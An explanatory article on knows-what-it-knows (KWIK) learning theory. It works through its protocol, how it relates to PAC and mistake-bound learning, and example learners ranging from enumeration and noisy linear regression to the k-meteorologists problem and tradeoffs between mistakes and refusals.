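# Knows-what-it-knows learning: when a learner can prove that it does not know

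## What a knows-what-it-knows learner promises

Knows-what-it-knows (KWIK) learning is a framework in computational learning theory, the field concerned with proving how much data an algorithm needs before its predictions are reliable. A KWIK learner works online, meaning that it receives inputs one at a time. For each input it must either predict the output accurately or answer "I don't know", and it may answer "I don't know" only a bounded number of times. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) defined the framework in *Knows What It Knows* to describe a feature shared by a family of exploring agents, including R-max. Each agent distinguished the quantities it had estimated accurately from those that needed more experience. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (2016) describes KWIK as the first formal framework for online learning with abstentions.

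### A path that regression never tries

Li and colleagues introduce the idea with a small navigation problem. In each episode, an agent walks from a start node to an end node by one of three paths. Each edge has a vector of three entries, each zero or one. The cost of crossing an edge is the dot product of its vector with a weight vector w = [1, 2, 0], found by multiplying the two entry by entry and adding the results. The agent knows the map and all the edge vectors, but not w, and it observes the costs of only the edges it crosses. The goal is to minimize the number of episodes in which the agent takes a path other than the lowest-cost one.

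All three paths include four edges with the vector [1, 1, 1], which cost 3 each. The top path adds two [0, 0, 1] edges, which cost nothing, for a total of 12. The middle path adds one [1, 0, 0] edge and comes to 13. The bottom path adds [0, 1, 1], at a cost of 2, and [0, 0, 0], for a total of 14. (Li and colleagues give the bottom path as 15 in one sentence and 14 in another. The edge vectors give 14, and the argument works with either.)

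Suppose the agent starts with the middle path because it has the fewest edges. It learns that [1, 1, 1] costs 3 and [1, 0, 0] costs 1. Least squares, the standard regression method, picks weights that minimise the squared error on these observations. Infinitely many weight vectors fit perfectly, because the first weight must be 1 but the other two can be any pair that sums to 2. Li and colleagues take [1, 1, 1] as the natural choice, and it is also the shortest vector that fits. With those weights, the agent estimates that the top path costs 14, the middle 13 and the bottom 14. It therefore takes the middle path again, observes the same costs, fits the same weights and repeats this forever. Its predictions are exactly right for every edge it crosses, so it never observes anything that could reveal the error.

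A different learner works out which costs follow from the data, without guessing w. The vector [0, 1, 1] equals [1, 1, 1] minus [1, 0, 0], so its cost must be 3 − 1 = 2 whatever w is. The bottom path must therefore cost 14, which the learner can work out before the agent has taken it. The vector [0, 0, 1] is not a linear combination of the observed vectors, so its cost could be anything, and the learner answers "I don't know". The agent then assumes that the unknown cost is zero, which can't be too high as long as no cost can be negative. Under that assumption the top path would cost 12, which is low enough to make it worth trying. In the second episode the agent crosses the unknown edge, observes a cost of 0, and has three independent equations for three weights. From then on it takes the top path.

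This agent chose badly once. The same reasoning guarantees that, for weight vectors with d entries, the agent in every episode either follows a cheapest path or observes the cost of a vector that is linearly independent of all the earlier ones. There can be at most d such vectors, and so at most d bad episodes.

### The protocol

The hypothesis class H is the set of functions that the learner treats as possible descriptions of the truth. In the navigation problem, H contains every function of the form w·x. A refusal, written ⊥, is the answer "I don't know". A run goes as follows.

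1. The learner and the environment both have H and two small numbers, the accuracy ε and the failure probability δ.
2. The environment picks a target function h* from H and keeps it for the whole run.
3. The environment picks an input x, by any rule it likes, and shows it to the learner.
4. The learner outputs either a prediction ŷ or a refusal.
5. A prediction must lie within ε of the true value y = h*(x). A single prediction outside that margin makes the entire run a failure. The learner does not see the outcome.
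6. After a refusal the learner does see the outcome, possibly with noise.

Steps 3 to 6 repeat indefinitely. The learner meets the standard if the probability of a failed run is at most δ and the number of refusals never exceeds B(ε, δ), the KWIK bound. Li and colleagues say the bound should be "ideally polynomial" in 1/ε, 1/δ and the parameters that describe H. *Exploring compact reinforcement-learning representations with linear regression* (2012) makes a polynomial bound part of the definition.

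Step 2 contains the largest assumption, realizability, which means that the true function h* is in the hypothesis class H. A learner can deduce the cost of [0, 1, 1] by subtraction only because it assumes that costs are linear. Li and colleagues also require the bound on refusals to hold when h* is outside H, although the answers need not be accurate in that case. So a learner whose hypothesis class is wrong must still stop refusing at some point.

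The framework assumes almost nothing about how the environment chooses inputs in step 3. The environment may show the same useless input a thousand times, or hold back the one informative input until the end. The learner cannot ask for better examples, and the bound must hold for the worst order of inputs. The environment cannot, however, change h* during learning.

Step 6 assumes that the learner observes the true outcome every time it refuses to predict. The observation can be noisy, as long as the noise averages out. Li and colleagues allow the exact outcome y, y with zero-mean noise added, or a 1 with probability y and a 0 otherwise. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) illustrates the 1-or-0 case with a biased coin. The learner has to predict the coin's bias rather than the next toss, and its accuracy is measured by how close it gets to that bias. Each refusal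 shows it only one toss.

Noise is also the reason for δ, since an unlucky series of tosses can mislead any method. With δ = 0.01, a KWIK learner completes at least 99 runs in 100 without an inaccurate answer, however many answers each run contains. This is stricter than being right 99% of the time, which would allow about ten errors in a thousand answers.

The bound on refusals stops the learner from meeting the accuracy requirement by never answering. This bound does not depend on the length of the run, so once the learner has used up its refusals, it must answer every later input. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) explains that if the learner saw the label in every round, KWIK would be the special case in which a wrong answer carries an infinite penalty and an abstention a finite one.

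### PAC and mistake-bound learning

KWIK draws on two older standards. Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, founded what became PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, studied incremental learners, which respond to each example as it arrives, and evaluated them by their total number of mistakes.

| | Who picks the inputs | When the learner sees the true output | What counts as failure |
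|---|---|---|---|
| PAC learner | A fixed probability distribution | During an initial training phase | Too many errors on new inputs from the same distribution |
| Mistake-bound learner | An adversary | After each mistake | More mistakes in total than the bound |
| KWIK learner | An adversary | After each refusal | One inaccurate answer, or more refusals than the bound |

Threshold functions on the real line are a very simple class that clearly shows how much the choice of inputs matters. Each function outputs 0 below some unknown cut and 1 above it. After n random examples, the learner knows that the cut lies between the highest input labeled 0 and the lowest labeled 1. The chance that another random input falls into that gap shrinks roughly like 1/n, so a PAC learner does well. An adversary would instead pick the midpoint of the gap every time. Each label only halves the gap, so the adversary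 can make a learner that guesses wrong every time and force one that must not guess to refuse every time. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, cite thresholds because they are learnable from random inputs, while adversarial inputs rule out any finite bound on mistakes.

KWIK is the strictest of the three standards, followed by mistake-bound learning and then PAC learning. A KWIK learner for a class of yes-or-no functions becomes a mistake-bound learner if it guesses wherever it would have refused, and it then makes at most as many mistakes as it would have made refusals. Li and colleagues note that a mistake-bound learner can in turn be converted into a PAC learner for the same class. The reverse direction is harder. For some classes, a KWIK learner must refuse exponentially more often than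 a mistake-bound learner errs, because it is not allowed to guess. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* attributes the difficulty to the requirement that the learner be "absolutely sure" before it predicts.

Later work has loosened nearly every part of this, including the rule about when the learner sees the outcome. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (2021) keeps the KWIK rule, under which the learner sees the outcome only when it abstains, and contrasts it with other work in which the learner sees the outcome only when it predicts. In relaxed versions of KWIK, the learner sees it either way. Which rule is realistic depends on the application. Blanchard and colleagues give the example of a processor that guesses which branch a program will take and starts work on it early. If the processor waits instead of guessing, it learns the right branch from the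 program, so abstaining provides the answer.

The same group of researchers also studies a compromise in which most inputs come from one fixed distribution, but an adversary may insert its own. Abstaining counts against the learner only on inputs from the distribution. For any class of fixed finite complexity, including thresholds, Blanchard and colleagues can limit a learner with access to the distribution to on the order of log T mistakes over T rounds, with at most two needless abstentions expected. Edelman and Goel (2026) prove in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that without this access, the combined number of mistakes and needless abstentions grows at least like √T, even for some very simple classes. These guarantees cover classes that KWIK cannot, but they allow wrong answers, and the bounds on those wrong answers grow with the number of rounds.

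### When the learner's own actions choose the data

The usual model for an agent that acts and learns is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the environment is in some state and the agent picks an action. The reward and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. Because the process may never end, researchers commonly discount future rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t for some γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away keeps about 35% of its value. The best policy maximizes the expected sum of discounted rewards. The navigation problem is an MDP with nodes as states, edges as actions and edge costs as negative rewards (it needs no discounting, since every walk ends). An agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities and rewards has to learn them from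 experience, and *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that researchers have used KWIK to bound how much experience that takes.

In this setting the PAC guarantee loses most of its value because, as Peshkin and Mukherjee explain in *Bounds on sample size for policy evaluation in Markov environments*, each policy induces its own distribution of experience, so there is no single fixed one. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also lists the agent's influence on its own data among the difficulties that supervised learning does not have.

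The least-squares agent trains on the edges of the middle path and, as long as it keeps its policy, will encounter only those edges in the future. Its error on that distribution is zero. A PAC guarantee would hold for this agent but be of no use to it, because the choice between paths depends on the cost of an edge that the distribution never produces.

A mistake-bound learner would not help the agent either. Such a learner improves when a mistake is revealed, but its overestimate for the top path keeps the agent from crossing the edge that would reveal it. The bound on mistakes still holds, because unchecked predictions don't count as mistakes. Nothing distinguishes the learner's wrong estimate for the top path from its correct estimate for the middle path, so the agent has no hint about where to look.

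KWIK addresses both problems. The accuracy requirement applies even to inputs chosen by an adversary, so it also applies to whatever inputs the agent's changing behaviour produces. Nobody has to model how the behaviour and the data affect each other. The learner's refusals to predict show where more experience would help. An agent can steer towards those places, as the one on the graph did in its second episode, and the KWIK bound limits how often it will have to.

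An agent could also hold back when the learner refuses to predict. Li and colleagues suggest applying this to anomaly detection and to settings where mistakes are serious, and a system that reliably flagged situations it had not learned to handle would be valuable well outside navigation puzzles. But the graph example shows that a learner does not refuse on everything new. After its first walk the agent had never crossed an edge with the vector [0, 1, 1] or [0, 0, 1], yet the learner refused only on [0, 0, 1], because linearity already fixed the cost of the other. If [0, 1, 1] had carried an extra cost that no weight vector can express, the learner would still have answered 2. A proof of this kind may therefore show only that an agent can tell when its observations leave the answer open within a set of possibilities that somebody else had to specify correctly beforehand, rather than that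 it can recognise the unfamiliar.

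## Finite lists and linear functions: learners that can prove what they know

The simplest set of possibilities is a finite list of hypotheses. If one of them is true and the observations carry no noise, a learner can cross off every hypothesis that an observation contradicts. The remaining hypotheses form the version space. For each new input, the learner works out what each of them predicts. If they all predict the same output, that output must be correct, because the true function is one of them. If any two differ, the learner refuses to predict. Li and colleagues call this the enumeration algorithm.

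The learner's KWIK bound is |H| − 1, where |H| is the number of hypotheses on the original list. The learner refuses only when at least two remaining hypotheses predict different outputs. It then sees the true output, which can match at most one of those two predictions, so it crosses off at least one hypothesis per refusal. Because it never crosses off the true hypothesis, only that one can be left after |H| − 1 refusals, and the learner never refuses again.

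### A fight in a bar

Li and colleagues illustrate enumeration with a bar that has n regular patrons. One of them, the instigator, starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another patron, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner sees who has come in and wants to predict whether a fight will break out. Each hypothesis names one patron as the instigator and a different one as the peacemaker, which makes n(n − 1) hypotheses and a bound of n(n − 1) − 1 refusals. (Li and colleagues give n(n − 1) for this example, one more than their own general rule allows.)

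The owner could instead memorise outcomes, refusing to predict the first time each group of patrons appears and repeating the recorded outcome whenever that group returns. With n patrons there are 2^n possible groups, so the owner may refuse 2^n times. For 20 patrons, memorising may take up to 1,048,576 refusals, while enumeration takes at most 379.

With three patrons, A, B and C, the example is small enough to work through by hand. There are six hypotheses, written with the instigator first: AB, AC, BA, BC, CA and CB. Suppose CB is true and the groups arrive in an awkward order.

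| Group in the bar | Surviving hypotheses that predict a fight | Outcome | Hypotheses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | AB, AC | No fight | BA, BC, CA, CB |
| A and B | BC | No fight | BA, CA, CB |
| B | BA | No fight | CA, CB |
| B and C | CA | No fight | CB |

The learner refuses on all four evenings. No order of groups could lead to a fifth refusal, because the outcome observed after the first one always eliminates at least two of the six hypotheses. The owner still hasn't seen a fight, but the learner can now predict one for any evening when C comes without B. It could have predicted a quiet evening for all three patrons together before observing anything, since under every hypothesis one of them is a peacemaker.

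This depends on the list being short. If H contained every possible function from groups to outcomes, the outcome for one group would imply nothing about any other, and no learner could do better than memorising.

### Infinitely many hypotheses

A version space can also start out infinite. In another of Li and colleagues' examples, the output for an input x is its distance from an unknown point c in the plane. If the first input is (0, 0) and the distance is 5, then c lies on a circle of radius 5. If the second input is (6, 0) and the distance is again 5, c also lies on a second circle, and the two circles meet only at (3, 4) and (3, −4).

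The learner doesn't know which of the two points is c, but this makes no difference for inputs on the horizontal axis, because each is equally far from both points. For instance, (10, 0) is √65, or about 8.06, from both. An adversary can show the learner a thousand inputs on that axis and it will answer every one correctly. The learner refuses for the third time at the first input off the axis. This refusal is the last, because the learner is then told the distance and can tell which point is c. In d dimensions the same method needs at most d + 1 refusals.

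Drawing the circles exactly requires exact distances. Li and colleagues had no bound for noisy measurements, and they left open whether there is a general way to make a noise-free KWIK learner handle noise. Researchers did find a way to handle it for coins and linear functions.

### Coins and dice

Suppose a biased coin lands heads with an unknown probability p. No series of tosses contradicts any value of p strictly between 0 and 1, so a learner that waits for a contradiction would never rule one out. It must instead treat some values as very unlikely, and it will sometimes be wrong. The failure probability δ limits how often this happens.

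Li and colleagues' coin learner refuses on the first T tosses, observes each one, and then predicts the fraction of heads, p̂, from that point on. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that an average of T independent values between 0 and 1 ends up far from its expected value:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2Tε²)

The learner needs the right-hand side to be at most δ. Taking logarithms and solving for T gives

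T ≥ (1/2ε²)·ln(2/δ)

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is ln 40 ≈ 3.689. Dividing by 2ε² = 0.02 gives 184.4, so the learner refuses 185 times. For ε = 0.01 it refuses about 18,400 times, because ten times the accuracy takes a hundred times the data. Extra confidence takes much less additional data. Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.001 at ε = 0.1 raises the number of refusals only from 185 to 381.

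The 185 tosses are enough for any number of later answers because the learner sees no outcome when it predicts, so its estimate stays the same after toss 185. The later answers are therefore either all accurate or all inaccurate, and the inequality has to cover only that one estimate.

A die works almost the same way. The learner estimates the probability of each face as it would for a coin, and each roll provides an observation for all six faces. The chance that at least one of the six estimates fails is at most the sum of their separate chances of failing (the union bound), so the learner allows each a failure probability of δ/6. With ε = 0.1 for each face and δ = 0.05, it needs 275 rolls.

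### Linear functions without noise

The navigation learner refused when a new edge vector was not a linear combination of the vectors it had already observed. This is the version-space test again, applied to an infinite class. The version space contains every weight vector w that fits the exact observations so far. If a new input x is a linear combination of earlier inputs, all of those weight vectors give it the same output. Otherwise, x has a component at right angles to every earlier input. Adding a multiple of that component to w leaves the earlier outputs unchanged and can move the output for x to any value, so the learner refuses. As in the navigation problem, the learner can refuse at most d times, where d is the number of entries in w.

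With noise, this rule allows predictions that can be very wrong. Suppose the learner has observed one output for (0.9, 0) and one for (0.9, 0.01). These inputs are linearly independent, so without noise their outputs would determine both weights. To recover the second weight, the learner subtracts the first output from the second and divides by 0.01. If each observation can be off by 0.1, the result can be off by 20. The learner therefore needs to measure how well the data support a prediction, rather than only check whether they determine one.

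### Two measures of uncertainty

Strehl and Littman built such a learner in *Online Linear Regression and Its Application to Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that the inputs and the weight vector have length at most 1, that outputs lie between −1 and 1, and that the noise averages zero. An adversary may choose each input after seeing all earlier inputs and outputs. The learner records each input on which it refused to predict, along with the noisy output it then observed.

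One of its measures shows whether the learner has recorded enough similar inputs for the noise to average out. Suppose the new input is a weighted sum of recorded inputs, x = q₁x₁ + … + q_m x_m. The same weighted sum of the recorded outcomes then estimates the output for x, and the noise in the estimate is the same weighted sum of the individual noise terms. If those terms are independent and equally variable, their combined standard deviation is that of a single observation multiplied by the length of the vector q = (q₁, …, q_m). For an input recorded m times, the learner can take an ordinary average, with every weight equal to 1/m, which gives q a length of 1/√m. Usually many different weighted sums produce the same x, and Strehl and Littman use the one with the shortest q, written q̄.

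The other measure is how much of the new input lies in directions the learner has hardly seen. The recorded inputs form the rows of a matrix X. The eigenvectors of XᵀX are directions at right angles to each other, and the eigenvalue of each direction is the sum of the squared components of the recorded inputs along it. Strehl and Littman treat a direction as hardly seen if its eigenvalue is below 1. The vector v̄ holds the components of the new input along those directions, and q̄ only has to account for the rest of the input.

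The learner predicts if ‖q̄‖ ≤ α₁ and ‖v̄‖ ≤ α₂, where ‖·‖ denotes length and α₁ and α₂ are thresholds. Otherwise it refuses to predict and adds the input and its outcome to the record. When it predicts, it uses the weight vector of length at most 1 with the smallest squared error on the record.

In this example, d = 2, the true weights are (0.6, 0.3), ε = 0.2, α₁ = 0.1 and α₂ = 0.05. The environment first shows (1, 0) repeatedly. After m refusals ‖q̄‖ is 1/√m, so the learner refuses 100 times and then begins to answer. Its 100 noisy outcomes average 0.62, close to the true value of 0.6. The table gives its responses to other inputs, each tested separately and not added to the record.

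| Inputs on record | New input | ‖q̄‖ | ‖v̄‖ | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of (1, 0) | (0.5, 0) | 0.05 | 0 | Predicts |
| 100 of (1, 0) | (0.9, 0.04) | 0.09 | 0.04 | Predicts |
| 100 of (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.06 | 0.8 | Refuses |
| 100 of (1, 0), 25 of (0, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.17 | 0 | Refuses |
| 100 of (1, 0), 100 of (0, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.10 | 0 | Predicts |

For (0.5, 0), the learner predicts 0.31, half of 0.62, and the true value is 0.30. The input (0.9, 0.04) has a small component in a direction with no data. The learner predicts anyway, because the weight in that direction is between −1 and 1, so the component can change the output by at most 0.04.

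The learner refuses on (0.6, 0.8) when it has no observations of the second direction, because most of the input is then unexplored. With 25 noisy observations of that direction, it still refuses because ‖q̄‖ = √(0.36/100 + 0.64/25) ≈ 0.17 is above the threshold. Once it has 100 observations of each direction, ‖q̄‖ is at most 0.1 for every permitted input, so it never refuses again. By then it has refused 200 times; without noise, it would have needed only two refusals.

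### Why the predictions are accurate

The proof starts from an inequality. Let Δ be the square root of the summed squared differences between the fitted and the true weights' predictions over all the recorded inputs. For any new input, Strehl and Littman show that

prediction error ≤ ‖q̄‖·Δ + 2‖v̄‖

The second term comes from the hardly-seen directions. Two weight vectors of length at most 1 differ by a vector of length at most 2, so on a component of length ‖v̄‖ their predictions can differ by at most 2‖v̄‖. Setting α₂ = ε/4 keeps this term below ε/2.

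Now suppose the learner makes a prediction with an error above ε. The first term must then exceed ε/2, and since ‖q̄‖ is at most α₁, Δ must exceed ε/(2α₁). This is large when α₁ is small, so the fitted weights would have to be badly wrong on the recorded inputs. But with high probability, weights that far off would fit the noisy outcomes worse than the true weights do, which contradicts the fact that the learner chose the weights with the smallest squared error. This probability argument works for one fixed weight vector at a time, while the learner chooses among infinitely many. Strehl and Littman therefore cover the possible weights with a finite grid and apply the union bound to its points.

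For this to work, α₁ has to be on the order of ε²/d, ignoring logarithms. In the example above, α₁ would be 0.02 rather than 0.1, and each direction would need about 2,500 observations instead of 100. The number of refusals is on the order of d/α₁² + d/α₂², again ignoring logarithms. The first term dominates, and substituting ε²/d for α₁ gives the KWIK bound of order d³/ε⁴.

This bound is polynomial, as the definition requires, but large. With ten weights and ε = 0.1, it comes to ten million refusals, ignoring constants and logarithms, compared with ten for the noise-free learner.

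### Attempts at a smaller bound

*Exploring compact reinforcement-learning representations with linear regression* replaces the two measures with one that covers both scarce data and unexplored directions. Its learner adds d artificial observations to the data, one along each coordinate axis, all with output zero. These distort the fit most where real data are scarce, so the size of the distortion can measure uncertainty. The learner refuses to predict for an input x when ‖Qx‖ reaches a threshold α, where Q = (I + XᵀX)⁻¹ and I is the identity matrix. After 100 observations of (1, 0), multiplying an input by Q divides its first entry by 101 and leaves its second entry unchanged.

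Counting the refusals is also simpler. The trace of Q (the sum of its diagonal entries) starts at d. Whenever the learner refuses and records an input x, the trace falls by ‖Qx‖²/(1 + x·Qx). The denominator is at most 2, so each refusal lowers the trace by at least α²/2. The trace stays above zero, so the learner refuses fewer than 2d/α² times.

The paper pairs this count with a threshold that hardly depends on d, so it claims a bound that grows almost in proportion to d instead of d³. This bound looks too low, because the proof treats the weights on the past noise terms as fixed in advance. They actually depend on later inputs, which an adversary can choose after seeing the earlier noise. Allowing for this requires a threshold smaller by a factor of roughly d, which raises 2d/α² back to the order of d³/ε⁴.

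Another approach lets the number of refusals depend on the length of the run. *Graphical Models for Bandit Problems* (2012) cites an algorithm by Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues that observes at most on the order of (d/ε²)·log(S/(εδ)) outcomes in S steps. For ten weights, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and a million steps, that is about 19,000, ignoring constant factors. Because this bound grows with S, though very slowly, it isn't a KWIK bound in the strict sense, which requires a single limit for runs of any length.

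Linear regression also helps in some cases where counting fails. *Exploring compact reinforcement-learning representations with linear regression* considers an action with several possible effects of unknown probability. For example, one effect might leave the agent holding object X and another might leave it holding object Y. If the agent already holds both, the learner can't tell which effect occurred, so it doesn't know which count to increase. The probability of a group of indistinguishable effects is the sum of their probabilities, and a sum is a linear function. The learner can therefore put a 1 in the input vector for each effect in the group and a 0 for each of the others, and record whether any effect in the group happened.

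### Combining learners

Small KWIK learners like these can be combined into larger ones. The easiest case is an input space that splits into separate parts. Suppose there are ten coins, and each input names the next coin. One learner per coin is enough, as long as each works to a failure probability of δ/10. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, each coin needs 300 refusals, for a total of 3,000 regardless of the order in which the coins appear. Li and colleagues call this the input-partition algorithm, and several well-known exploring agents learn their environments this way. Similarly, when an output has several components, each component gets its own learner, and the combined learner refuses if any of them does.

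Learners are harder to combine when they make competing predictions about the same inputs. Suppose the true hypothesis lies in one of k classes, each with its own KWIK learner, and nobody knows which class. Without noise, Li and colleagues' union algorithm runs all k learners side by side. It refuses if any learner refuses or if any two disagree, then discards every learner whose answer was wrong. It can discard at most k − 1 learners, so its KWIK bound is the sum of the k separate bounds plus k − 1. (Li and colleagues print 1 − k in the stated result, but their argument gives k − 1.) Enumeration is the special case in which each class contains a single hypothesis and its learner never refuses.

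Their example uses two classes of function: straight lines and distances from an unknown point on the number line. The input 2 has output 2, and the input 8 has output 4. Only the line x/3 + 4/3 passes through both observations, and only the point 4 is at the right distance from both inputs. For the input 1, the line learner predicts 5/3 and the distance learner predicts 3. Neither refuses to predict, because each class allows only one answer. The union learner refuses because the two predictions differ. When it receives the true output, 3, it discards the line learner and uses the distance learner from then on.

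### The k meteorologists

If the observations are noisy, one bad prediction is no longer enough to discard a learner. *The Adaptive k-Meteorologists Problem and Its Application to Structure Learning* (Diuk, Li and Leffler, 2009) illustrates the difficulty with someone who has just moved to a town with k radio and TV stations. Every morning each station's meteorologist gives a probability of rain, and every evening the newcomer writes down whether it rained. In the basic version of the problem, one meteorologist always gives the true probability. The newcomer can't find out which one by counting how often it rains in given conditions, because an adversary chooses the conditions and may never repeat them.

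Diuk and colleagues compare the meteorologists by squared error instead, an idea that Li and colleagues had outlined. A forecast's error for the day is (p − z)², where p is the forecast probability of rain and z is 1 if it rained and 0 if it didn't. When the true probability is r, the expected error is (p − r)² + r(1 − r). The second term is the same for every meteorologist, so the one who gives the true probability has the lowest expected error.

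Suppose the chance of rain is 0.8 each day, and one meteorologist forecasts 0.8 while another forecasts 0.5. On a dry day, the accurate forecaster has a squared error of 0.64 and the other only 0.25. But over many days, wet and dry, their average errors approach 0.16 and 0.25, respectively. The learner needs enough days to be confident that the difference isn't luck.

If all the remaining forecasts lie within ε of each other, the learner predicts the midpoint between the highest and the lowest. This prediction is accurate even though the learner may not know which forecaster is right. If the forecasts are further apart, the learner declines to predict, observes the weather and updates the comparison for every pair of forecasters whose forecasts differed by at least ε/2. Once it has compared a pair on the order of (1/ε²)·ln(k/δ) times, it discards the forecaster with the larger total error.

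The number of refusals is at most on the order of (k/ε²)·ln(k/δ). Diuk and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same order, so no learner could do better by more than a constant factor. Their adversary arranges the inputs so that the learner has to eliminate the k − 1 wrong meteorologists one after another, and each elimination is as hard as finding out which of two slot machines pays better. The constants also matter. In Li and colleagues' version for two learners, telling them apart takes up to 3,276 refusals at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, compared with one when there is no noise.

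In the adaptive version, each meteorologist is a KWIK learner that is still learning. The combined learner also refuses to predict whenever one of them does, so the total bound includes their separate KWIK bounds. The meteorologists must also work to stricter settings of ε/8 and δ/(k + 1). Diuk and colleagues apply this to a robot that must learn which of its sensors matters for predicting how it will move over the ground. One meteorologist uses surface colour, another uses surface texture and a third uses an infrared reading, and comparing their errors identifies the useful one.

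### Unfamiliar does not mean new

As in the navigation problem, all of these learners refuse when the data and the hypothesis class together do not determine the output, whether or not the input is new. The bar owner's learner correctly predicts a fight when C comes in alone, although it has never seen that happen. The noisy linear learner has seen (1, 0) ninety-nine times when it refuses on it for the hundredth time. It can also become able to predict the output for (0.6, 0.8) without being shown that input, because observations of (1, 0) and (0, 1) supply the missing information. Only the memorising learner refuses on every new input and no others, because its hypothesis class includes every possible function.

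The hypothesis class therefore matters as much as the data in deciding when a learner refuses. The line learner, the distance learner and the union learner all had the same two observations when the input 1 arrived. The first two gave different answers, and only the union learner, which had the larger class, refused. Someone who wants a learner to be more cautious about unfamiliar situations can give it more hypotheses, including ones that seem unlikely, but it will also refuse more often. In a finite list without noise, each extra hypothesis raises the bound on refusals by one. With noisy yes-or-no outcomes, the increase is on the order of (1/ε²)·ln(k/δ). That is manageable for a few hundred hypotheses, but a list of all the rules that might govern even a modest number of yes-or-no features can run into the billions.

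## One exception among a billion inputs: the cost of never guessing

A list of hypotheses can run into the billions even if each hypothesis is very simple. Suppose an input consists of n yes-or-no features, so there are 2^n possible inputs, and exactly one of them has a positive output. Each hypothesis is that a particular input is the exception. Theorists call this set of hypotheses the class of singletons. For n = 30, it has 1,073,741,824 members.

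A mistake-bound learner makes at most one error on this class. It answers "negative" until it gets an input wrong, and that input must be the exception. A KWIK learner can't do this, because any input it hasn't seen might be the exception. It has to refuse on each new input, and a negative outcome rules out only one hypothesis. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010), in *Trading off Mistakes and Don’t-Know Predictions*, point out that the learner may therefore refuse 2^n − 1 times. With n = 30 and one input per second, that would take 34 years.

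Allowing a failure probability δ barely reduces the number of refusals. With δ = 0.05, a learner could pick 5% of all possible inputs at random before the run and answer "negative" on those without checking. The exception is among them with probability 5%, which δ permits, but the learner avoids only 5% of the refusals. No other strategy avoids more on average, because if the exception is equally likely to be any input, every unchecked answer adds the same 1 in 2^n to the chance of failure.

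More ordinary classes, such as conjunctions, also contain singletons. A conjunction is a rule such as "feature 1 is on, feature 4 is off and feature 7 is on", and its output is positive only if every condition holds. A conjunction with a condition for each of the n features is positive on exactly one input, so every singleton is a conjunction. A KWIK learner for conjunctions may therefore have to refuse at least as often as one for singletons. Li and colleagues gave a lower bound on the order of 2^(n/2) refusals in 2008 and raised it to the order of 2^n in 2011. For n = 30, the first is about 33,000 and the second is over a billion.

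A mistake-bound learner makes at most n + 1 errors on conjunctions over n features, or 31 for n = 30. It starts with a list of all 2n possible conditions and answers "positive" only if the input meets every condition on the list. At first no input can meet them all, since the list requires each feature to be both on and off. After its first error, the learner removes the n conditions that the input failed to meet, and after each later error it removes at least one more.

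Suppose now that "positive" means "dangerous". A plant has 30 on-off readings, one combination precedes an accident, and nobody has any idea which. The guessing learner will make only one error, which will be to call the dangerous combination safe. The KWIK learner never makes that error, but it can't call any combination safe until somebody has checked it. The rarer the exception, the more harmless combinations somebody has to check for each dangerous one.

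Real hazards usually leave more clues than the bound allows for, since it assumes that the danger could be anywhere and that checking one combination reveals nothing about any other. A justified theory of what makes a combination dangerous would shrink the hypothesis class and so reduce the number of refusals. Without one, someone has to supply an outcome after each refusal, such as a mentor whom the agent asks for help. The bound also applies to neural networks, since a single artificial neuron can pick out exactly one combination.

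### Allowing a few mistakes

Sayedi and colleagues relax the rule that a learner may never answer wrongly, and allow it up to k mistakes. The learner sees the true output in every round, whether it predicted or refused. They ask how many refusals each permitted mistake can prevent.

Suppose a learner has a list of a million hypotheses and may make one mistake. For each input, it counts how many surviving hypotheses predict "positive" and how many "negative". If the smaller group has fewer than 1,000 members, the learner predicts with the majority. Otherwise it refuses. Each refusal removes at least 1,000 hypotheses, whichever group was wrong, so there can be at most 1,000 refusals before the mistake. If a prediction is wrong, the majority drops out and fewer than 1,000 hypotheses survive. The learner then switches to enumeration, which never guesses and needs fewer than 1,000 further refusals.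 The total is at most 2,000 refusals, compared with 999,999 for a learner that may make no mistakes.

Sayedi and colleagues connect this with a well-known puzzle. Someone has two identical eggs and wants to find the highest floor of a tall building from which an egg survives a fall, in as few drops as possible. With only one egg, they would have to start at the first floor and go up one floor at a time. With two, they can go up in large steps with the first egg and, if it breaks, use the second to test the floors within the last step one by one. In a building with a million floors, equal steps of 1,000 floors take up to about 2,000 drops. Making each step one floor shorter than the one before is better, because each additional drop of the first egg then leaves one floor fewer to test with the second. Steps of 1,414 floors, then 1,413, then 1,412 and so on cover the whole building and take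 at most 1,414 drops in total.

A broken egg corresponds to a mistake, and a learner allowed k mistakes has k + 1 eggs. If the learner also lowers its threshold after each refusal, allowing one mistake reduces the number of refusals to about √(2|H|), or 1,414 for a million hypotheses.

For k mistakes, the learner starts with a threshold of |H|^(k/(k+1)) and recalculates it from the surviving hypotheses after each mistake. The bound is (k + 1)·|H|^(1/(k+1)) refusals. With a million hypotheses and k = 2, the first threshold is 10,000, which allows at most 100 refusals before the first mistake. At most 10,000 hypotheses survive that mistake, the threshold drops to 100, and the learner can refuse another 100 times before the second. Enumeration of the last 100 hypotheses brings the total to 300. (As printed, the algorithm would still guess against a minority of one hypothesis after its last permitted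 mistake. It has to switch to enumeration at that point.)

| Mistakes allowed | Most refusals, for a million hypotheses |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | about 1,414 |
| 2 | 300 |
| 5 | 60 |
| 19 | 0 |

The last row shows a learner that always predicts what the majority of surviving hypotheses predict. Each mistake eliminates at least half of them, so after 19 mistakes only one of the million can be left.

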